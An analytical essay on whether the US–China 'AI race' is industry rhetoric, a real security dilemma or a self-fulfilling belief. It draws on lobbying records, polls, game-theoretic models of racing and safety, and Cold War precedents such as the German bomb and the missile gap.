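In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them. Lawfare collected some of the arguments for this moratorium. The head of a trade organisation called it "important in the race against China", a lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. But on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes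 to 1. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a compromise but abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The vote was an exception. Race framing seems to work best when it is hard to identify the people a policy would hurt, but in this case they were clearly governors and parents' groups.

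Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. The order described the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose rules the government considered too strict. Because a president cannot repeal a state law, the White House still had to ask Congress for preemption in March 2026.

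Companies have also put money into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched one called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two others. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

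Spending on lobbyists has grown as well. *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found 265 per cent more AI lobbying in 2025 than in 2022. Only 30 per cent of the lobbyists worked for software and services companies, and the others represented clients such as hospitals, media companies, banks and manufacturers. The Chamber of Commerce employed the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63. These figures show how much companies care about AI policy, but not what their lobbyists said or how often they mentioned China.

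China may not be companies' main argument against AI regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) classified the ways in which companies influence AI regulation. The most common framing was that "regulation stifles innovation", according to The University Network's *Study*, a news summary of the paper. Companies made that argument long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, and they could keep making it if the worry disappeared. Race framing adds a reason for urgency, and it may persuade politicians who are usually happy to regulate business.

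### How far politicians have adopted the framing

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how senators and witnesses talked about AI in six hearings in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 15 hours and had 21 witnesses. She grouped short passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses kept expressing and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American AI companies stand for American values. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism". For example, the chief executive of a deepfake-detection company warned the senators not to copy China's "state-driven approach" to regulation, and an Nvidia scientist wanted them to weigh security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried about how to promote AI that strengthens open societies when China wanted AI to reinforce the values of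 its Communist Party.

Leach's witness list is more mixed than her statement that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Eight of the 21 are classed purely as industry, and the list includes several well-known critics of the industry, such as Gary Marcus and Margaret Mitchell. She gives examples of the three beliefs but does not count how often each came up. Her study is good evidence that several Democratic senators shared a vocabulary with the companies, but weaker evidence that the senators learned it from them. Coons, for example, could have formed his view of the Communist Party independently of Nvidia.

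These hearings were also not very hostile to regulation. At the first one, in May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, at another Senate hearing, called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to the race if America required advance approval, as in Europe. Altman said it would be "disastrous". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this exchange, that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules to dominate AI.

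Altman's reversal looks bad, but it doesn't show which statement he believed. Between the two statements, DeepSeek released its model, which made the Chinese competition more serious, and a new president who disliked regulation took office. The first proposal may also have been as self-interested as the second, since licences would have been easier for OpenAI to get than for a small newcomer.

In May 2026, Trump publicly cited the AI race to justify postponing an order that was his own government's plan for reviewing new models. The review would have been voluntary, so it could hardly have reduced America's lead by much. If Trump had weighed that effect, it is difficult to see why the order would have worried him. He may have disliked the order for other reasons, and companies may have asked him to stop it.

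Several of Trump's officials had also worked for or invested in companies that benefit from describing AI as a race. Michael Kratsios, who signed the Action Plan's introduction, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These officials may well believe what they say about China, in which case the companies would not need to deceive them.

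### What the public thinks

If the race is a myth meant to make people accept fewer rules, it has not worked on most Americans. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Yet about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most people apparently want to be ahead and keep the rules, so they accept part of the idea of a race but reject claim 5.

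Other polls had similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 per cent of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that voters opposed the moratorium on state laws by about three to one.

The wording of these questions probably increased support for rules. Hardly anyone is against "safety", and Gallup mentioned slower development in its question but not the possibility that China would take the lead. Survey respondents also don't have to make an actual decision. A senator who hears that a particular test will delay America by three months might decide differently from a voter who hears that AI should be safe.

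### Companies that asked for costly measures

The dispute over chip export controls is a problem for a simple version of the ideology view, which predicts that companies will bring up China only to get things that are good for business. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic has repeatedly asked for tighter controls, which would reduce the sales of the chipmakers it depends on. The AI Now Institute acknowledged in 2025 that the arms race had become a "double-edged sword" for the industry, since the controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and hurt Oracle.

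Anthropic benefits commercially from its position. Chips that cannot go to China are available to American buyers, and a Chinese competitor without them will find it harder to catch up. But in September 2025 the company stopped selling its services to businesses under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its leaders probably believe at least part of what they say about China, though a company could also do this to please the government or improve its image.

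Anthropic's positions also show that someone can believe in the race and want regulation. In June 2025 Amodei argued publicly against the moratorium on state laws, while continuing to warn that authoritarian states might get powerful AI first. His company later supported SB 53. So people can accept claims 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion that rules should be removed. This counts against both deregulators who treat that conclusion as obvious and critics who treat anyone worried about China as an ally of the deregulators.

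The idea of a race for AGI did not come only from business. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the plan to use computing power as a choke point back to AI alignment circles, whose researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, indirectly contributed to the plan with early papers on the strategic effects of openness in AI development. Washington think tanks and officials such as Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later adopted the approach. Many people in the alignment circles feared the technology and wanted more control over it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that companies invented the race to escape control.

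The US government has not behaved quite as if it were in an all-out race, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that it repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means of building it. In November 2026 it tightened them with the rule on remote access to chips. The best explanation for both is probably that officials in the same administration disagree about what the race is, and that companies support whichever faction suits them.

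### The critics' own interests

The critics have funders and political aims too. Hashim, a co-author of *When the Chips are Down*, edits Transformer, whose main funder, by its own account, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two think tanks that, according to Transformer, helped persuade Biden's officials that there was a race to AGI, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. It has therefore paid for some of the race story and some of the criticism of it.

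The AI Now Institute had campaigned for antitrust enforcement before it analysed how companies use China as an argument against such enforcement. Both its directors had advised Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission while it was trying to break up Meta. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, a position that is easier to defend if China is not racing.

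The critics have motives too, so dismissing claims because of motive would mean dismissing theirs along with the companies'. The critics' best points don't depend on motive, because anyone can look up whether China has a data protection law or compare what OpenAI wants on copyright with what it argues in court. Their claim that China is not trying to win a race to AGI is more important than either of these, but it is much harder to check because it concerns the plans of a secretive government.

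## The view that the race describes real structural pressure

People who believe in the race reply that this uncertainty about China's plans itself causes the race. American officials can't be sure what China wants, and even a peaceful Chinese government might change its aims once it had powerful AI. That is enough to start a security dilemma, in which both countries speed up even though nobody has deceived anyone.

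### Why a state might not dare to hold back

This reasoning belongs to a school of international relations called realism, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but nobody can reliably force a powerful state to comply with a treaty. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that this situation pushes states towards similar behaviour even when their governments and beliefs are very different, because states that neglect their own security tend to suffer for it.

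The United States and China could promise each other to develop AI more slowly, but neither could enforce the promise or easily check that the other was keeping it. AI is much harder for inspectors to count than missiles, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A data centre looks much the same from the outside whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous new model. A country that kept its promise might therefore fall behind before it learned that the other had cheated.

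Realists can point to the Biological Weapons Convention as a bad precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Cheating was easy because the treaty had no system of inspections. But cheating gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage over the United States, even though the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how much a cheater would gain.

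Realists also don't think every rivalry has to become a race. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is mild when defence is easier than attack and a state can tell whether its neighbour is preparing to attack or defend. With AI, the two seem hard to tell apart, since the same model can find software flaws for a defender to repair or an attacker to exploit. Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

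### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that being first to superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology that was twenty or thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and perhaps even a lead of months if AI improves itself quickly.

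He admits he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. In 2024 he thought the party had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but that once it did, China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He dismisses the hope for an international safety treaty as "fanciful". Two governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that if they fell months behind, they might never catch up, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same.

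Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly for the sake of safety, because a country two years ahead can spend six months making sure it controls its AI, while a country two months ahead cannot. This is the comparison of *D* with *L* again, but the deregulators want to cut the delay, whereas he wants a lead longer than the delay.

The essay describes a decisive lead better than it shows that anyone will get one. Iraq was decades behind and had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find hidden submarines and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attempt, even by a superintelligence.

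In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei made a related argument about chips. If China could get millions of advanced chips, the United States and China would both have extremely capable AI, in a "bipolar world". He feared that China would then pull ahead because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would lead alone. Amodei was unsure how long their lead would last, but thought they might make it durable, since AI can help build better AI. A writer for 404 Media objected, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices.

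Amodei's company, Anthropic, wants the United States and its allies to lead by 12 to 24 months, and its *2028* (2026) estimates that they could secure that lead by 2028. They would have to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese developers from copying American models by training on their output. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a close contest to be bad for safety, because companies would release models sooner with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed while the American lead is large.

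Anthropic agrees with the Lawfare writer that AI has no finish line, so it prefers to call the competition a continuing contest for advantage instead of a race. This makes its position more believable than Aschenbrenner's but also less urgent, since a country that falls behind in a continuing contest can usually recover. Anthropic answers that an advantage in chips will compound as AI does more of the research, a milder version of the reasoning behind a decisive strategic advantage.

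### What a rival might do to stop the leader

If Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence could do, China would have a strong reason to stop the United States from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI would therefore be a mistake. A rival that thought the project could succeed would try to sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks on training runs, and if necessary by attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage could deter both countries from trying for dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to make more chips in the United States in case of a war over Taiwan.

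The critics' history describes Schmidt and Wang as promoters of the race, yet both signed an argument against trying to win it outright. They still accept the realist premise that states cannot rely on each other's good intentions, but they disagree with Aschenbrenner about where the pressure leads. This disagreement matters for policy because a government could believe everything he says about superintelligence and still conclude that racing towards it would be reckless.

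Deterrence of this kind might not work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and that it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

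### How Biden's officials talked about China

Biden's senior officials reportedly focused on China in private too, which suggests that the race was not only a story for the public. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column from the last days of Biden's presidency, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen describe many conversations with these officials on background, meaning that journalists could use what they said without naming them. The officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation came back to China. VandeHei and Allen wrote that each decision aimed "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

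Officials who have these conversations with reporters on background know that their views may appear in print, and the column only paraphrases them. An internal exercise is harder to explain as a performance. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan organised one from the White House Situation Room in 2022, when he was Biden's national security adviser. Officials from across the government worked through possible outcomes of an AI arms race with China, including trade wars, armed conflict and the arrival of AGI. The government then restricted chip exports, against the interests of some of America's most valuable companies.

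Sullivan's public statements were consistent with this. When a reporter asked him in January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he said China and Russia would be easy answers and talked about the speed of AI instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). But he also told the Axios columnists that Trump should seek a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping. A year later, out of office, he wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country could safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers.

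Biden's officials were therefore probably sincere, which counts against the idea that they knowingly repeated an industry's sales pitch. Their sincere beliefs may still have been wrong, as Snyder's theory of blowback would predict. They also could have felt the pressure without believing in a single winner. The Axios columnists, for example, share much of their alarm but expect both countries to end up with very advanced AI.

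### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In 1950 two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would have been better off keeping quiet. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the game to two countries such as the United States and China.

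Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gains *A*, and the other country gains *B* from using the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

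Abraham and colleagues use only letters, but numbers make the game easier to follow. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *c* is 1 and *x* is 0.25, a country that accelerates alone can expect a payoff of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. The other payoffs are calculated the same way and listed with the American one first.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
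| **US: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. A more cautious president would not change the result unless that president also saw the payoffs differently.

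In general, the advantage of speed is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever that advantage is greater than *c*. The table shows what two rational governments would do if these were the payoffs, but it isn't evidence that they are, because anyone can make the model produce a race by choosing a large *A* and a small *c*.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma should want someone to force them all to hold back, and some AI developers now say they want this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. This fits the structural view well,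 although a company already ahead might also want everyone to slow down.

Governments can also change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose that both agree to hold back, that each will accelerate for good if it catches the other cheating, and that their earnings before AGI are the same at either pace. Cheating then benefits a country only if the chance of AGI arriving before the other side can react is greater than *c* divided by the advantage of speed, which is one half with the numbers above. An agreement could therefore survive even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

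This helps explain why Aschenbrenner is so pessimistic about treaties. He expects AI to improve so fast near the end of the race that a cheater could win before anyone noticed. If AGI is years away, or inspectors can spot cheating within weeks, treaties look much more promising under the same model.

### When both sides would rather hold back

The game changes if acceleration is more dangerous. Raise *c* from 1 to 3 and leave everything else as it was.

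| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now the United States prefers to hold back if China does, because 6 is better than 5, but it still prefers to accelerate if China accelerates. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers to go after the stag, but only if the others do too.

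Fear alone can still cause a race in this game. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back only if it thinks the chance that China will do so is more than two thirds. The threshold is the advantage of speed divided by *c*. If *c* were 2.1, only just above that advantage, the United States would have to be about 95 per cent sure that China would hold back, but if *c* were 10, a 20 per cent chance would be enough. Verification therefore matters most when the two governments think the danger and the prize are about equal.

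*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster has to be for this game to apply. In the post's model, a country that builds superintelligence alone either wins or destroys everyone. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, because it concerns what a country would do if it knew that China was holding back. But the more a country fears losing, the surer it has to be that China is holding back before it does the same.

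The writer concludes that an agreement should be possible by the AI companies' own estimates, since Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But the American and Chinese governments would have to make the agreement, and their estimates may be much lower. Both would also have to be worried. If China's leaders thought the risk was 20 per cent and America's thought it was close to zero, the Americans would still want to race, and the Chinese would be right not to trust them.

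*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that believers in the race already accept most of what an assurance game requires. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it invites war, and the winner might lose control of it. States that put their own survival first should therefore prefer a joint limit they can trust. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts both dangers, but a weaker one to someone who thinks AI will be safe by default. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

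A smaller prize for winning has much the same effect as a greater danger. If the loser in the first table can copy most of what the winner built, *B* rises from 2 to 8. With *c* still at 1, the advantage of speed falls from 2 to 0.5 and mutual restraint becomes stable. So a short-lived American lead would weaken the case for racing, even if AGI were immensely valuable.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once China has accelerated, the United States gains no safety by holding back. If a second accelerated project instead doubled the danger, raising the harm from 3 to 6, the United States would get 0 by joining in and 1 by staying careful. It would then have no reason to race, because holding back would be better whatever China did.

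### Racing to the precipice

Each country in the RAND model chooses between only two speeds, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team can choose any safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, it has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

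A team that wins the race and succeeds gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who succeeds, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, the speed a team gains by giving up a fifth of full safety, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by going just below 0.4. The second team's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and take the lead. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Its expected payoff would then be no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it would get by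 losing, so it would have no reason to try.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of 0.4 and no more. The paper's formula gives the same answer: the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Other values give these probabilities of disaster:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
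| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

In the formula, doubling the lead helps exactly as much as halving the enmity, so it supports both Amodei's case for a large democratic lead and Ferguson's case for détente. But pursuing one may undermine the other. If export controls doubled America's lead but also doubled the enmity between the two countries, the leader would be no safer. Enmity depends partly on what each side believes about the other, so talk about the race could also change it.

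Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can raise the risk of disaster. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know neither. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when teams know no capabilities and about 67 per cent in the other two cases. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is zero when teams know no capabilities, about 56 per cent when each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. Teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while teams without any information can't tell whether a cut would help.

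In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers had almost no idea where they stood, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Companies now test their models on the same public benchmarks and have a fair idea of who is ahead. This is a problem for supporters of verification, because inspectors who confirm that a rival is keeping its promises may also reveal how capable its AI is. Ideally, an agreement would let each country check the other's precautions without learning much about its capability.

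More competitors usually add to the danger. At an enmity of 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent when teams have no information, and from 67 to 83 per cent when all information is public.

The model assumes that cutting precautions always makes a team faster, and it has no regulator. Adding one shows when a safety rule would make the leader lose the race. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If a law forces only the leader up to 0.6, and the leader does no more than the law requires, the second team overtakes it with a safety level just below 0.4, and the chance of disaster is still about 60 per cent. If the law covers both teams, the second team can't go below 0.6. The leader can then raise its level to almost 0.8 and still win, which reduces the chance of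 disaster to about 20 per cent.

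## The view that race talk creates the race it describes

The game models assume that each country fears the other, without explaining why. Supporters of a third view accept that governments and companies now feel real pressure to hurry, but think that years of calling AI a race produced much of it.

### How talk could start a race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote their paper in November 2017, four months after China published its national plan for AI, when it still seemed possible to change how people talked about AI development. They asked what AI researchers could do about the risks, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation. They thought some of the competition was real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers.

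In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the stronger claim that the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Hay and Rosamond described a similar process, in which ministers cut taxes to win a contest that their own cuts had started, but in the AI race the security dilemma drives the process.

Declaring a race makes the dilemma worse. If the American government announces that it wants dominance while it helps companies build data centres, Chinese officials have to consider that it may be serious, so they invest more in chips. American officials then cite that investment as proof of a race when they ask for more funding, and after a few rounds of this, officials can describe a race without exaggerating.

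Chinese spending is weak evidence for the officials' reasoning because it would look much the same whether China had planned it for years or was reacting to the announcement. The fact that two countries are hurrying also doesn't show that hurrying is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast may not be good even for the people doing it, though she admits this is hard to get across when they all say they are racing.

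In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described a problem that officials face. In his "spiral model", both states mostly want to be safe, and each frightens the other by arming. In his "deterrence model", one state is aggressive and takes any concession as a sign of weakness. A government that sees its rival arming can't easily tell which situation it is in, and the right policy for one is dangerous in the other.

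Alexander Wendt put more weight on what states believe. In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), he argued that the absence of a world government doesn't by itself make states enemies, because they learn whom to fear from how they treat each other. He later pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones. Likewise, no American official says the country has to beat France in AI. A realist would answer that France is too far behind to matter, but that reasoning doesn't explain why Americans worry less about the larger British arsenal.

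Talk can start a race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country's best choice is the same whatever it expects its rival to do. With the payoffs used earlier, China should hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that the United States will too. An American speech about dominance that lowers China's estimate from 80 to 50 per cent would therefore start a race that both governments wanted to avoid.

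So people who blame the talk for the race have to believe either that both governments would rather hold back if they trusted each other, or that the talk makes them value victory more, which would raise the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### The German atomic bomb

American physicists' fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, warned that German bombs could fall on the United States in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that German scientists knew what he knew and had started earlier.

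That same month, Germany decided not to try to build an atomic bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), the armaments minister Albert Speer and the programme's physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while any real possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, whose mission searched German laboratories behind the advancing armies, determined that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable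 time, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts.

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and it didn't slow down when its original purpose, building an atomic bomb before Germany did, disappeared. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after it became clear that there was no race with Germany. The United States then used the bomb on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme either.

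The American race against Germany to build an atomic bomb was mistaken, but it was not self-fulfilling. The Manhattan Project was secret, so it could hardly provoke the Germans, who thought it very unlikely that anyone would succeed during the war. It did provoke the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer printed papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies confirmed it. Stalin ordered an all-out programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the Soviet Union couldn't have done so that quickly without the rushed American project and the secrets Soviet spies stole from it.

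The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, expects the same with AGI. The United States could probably build it before China, because only the United States is racing. But China would then know that AGI was possible and start a crash programme, and Gwern asks what the Americans would do with their lead of a year or two. In this scenario, as in 1945, the rival reacts to a working machine much more than to talk, and Flyorov had become suspicious because the Americans had gone quiet. Governments that stop mentioning a race but keep running one may therefore gain very little.

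The American physicists weren't foolish, either. Even the Bulletin's article, which warns against false races, calls them "surely right" to have pushed for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. The case against them is much stronger for 1944, when the government had good evidence that Germany was no longer a competitor.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first two satellites followed within weeks. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from an intelligence estimate written in response. According to the estimate, the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority and might have been on a "crash" basis. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

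The missile gap was in America's favour. The official forecast in early 1960 was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, but according to the space historian Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that Siberia wasn't full of missiles came only in late 1961.

| ICBMs in 1961 | Number |
|---|---|
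| Soviet, as forecast in early 1960 | 140–200 |
| Soviet, US Air Force view in September 1961 | about 50 |
| Soviet, official US estimate in September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Soviet, according to Daniel Ellsberg | 4 |
| American | about 40 |

Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at RAND, wrote in his memoirs that the September estimate had found four Soviet missiles. The declassified text, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, gives 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg misremembered the estimate, but his number was probably closer to the truth, since later histories count only a handful of working launch pads. Even by the official figures, the earlier forecast was too high by a factor of at least five.

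The United States kept building missiles after it knew this, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced how far ahead the country was. A year later Nikita Khrushchev was putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs, with about 1,600 built or under construction to America's 1,054.

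The September estimate contains evidence both for and against seeing this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and had built so few only because the first model was too cumbersome and a better one was on the way. The analysts also expected Soviet plans to depend increasingly on American ones, for instance on how many protected missile sites the United States built. So the Soviets would presumably have built many of the better missiles whatever Americans said, but American fear probably led them to build more.

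The Soviet Union also encouraged belief in the gap. Its propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", in the estimate's words, so Khrushchev helped to start a contest that he was losing. Domestic interests played a part too. The Air Force, which operated the American missiles, expected about 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125. According to a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it". In an anthology described in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, argues that such domestic pressures can drive an arms competition as much as real strategic need.

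### China's chips before and after the export controls

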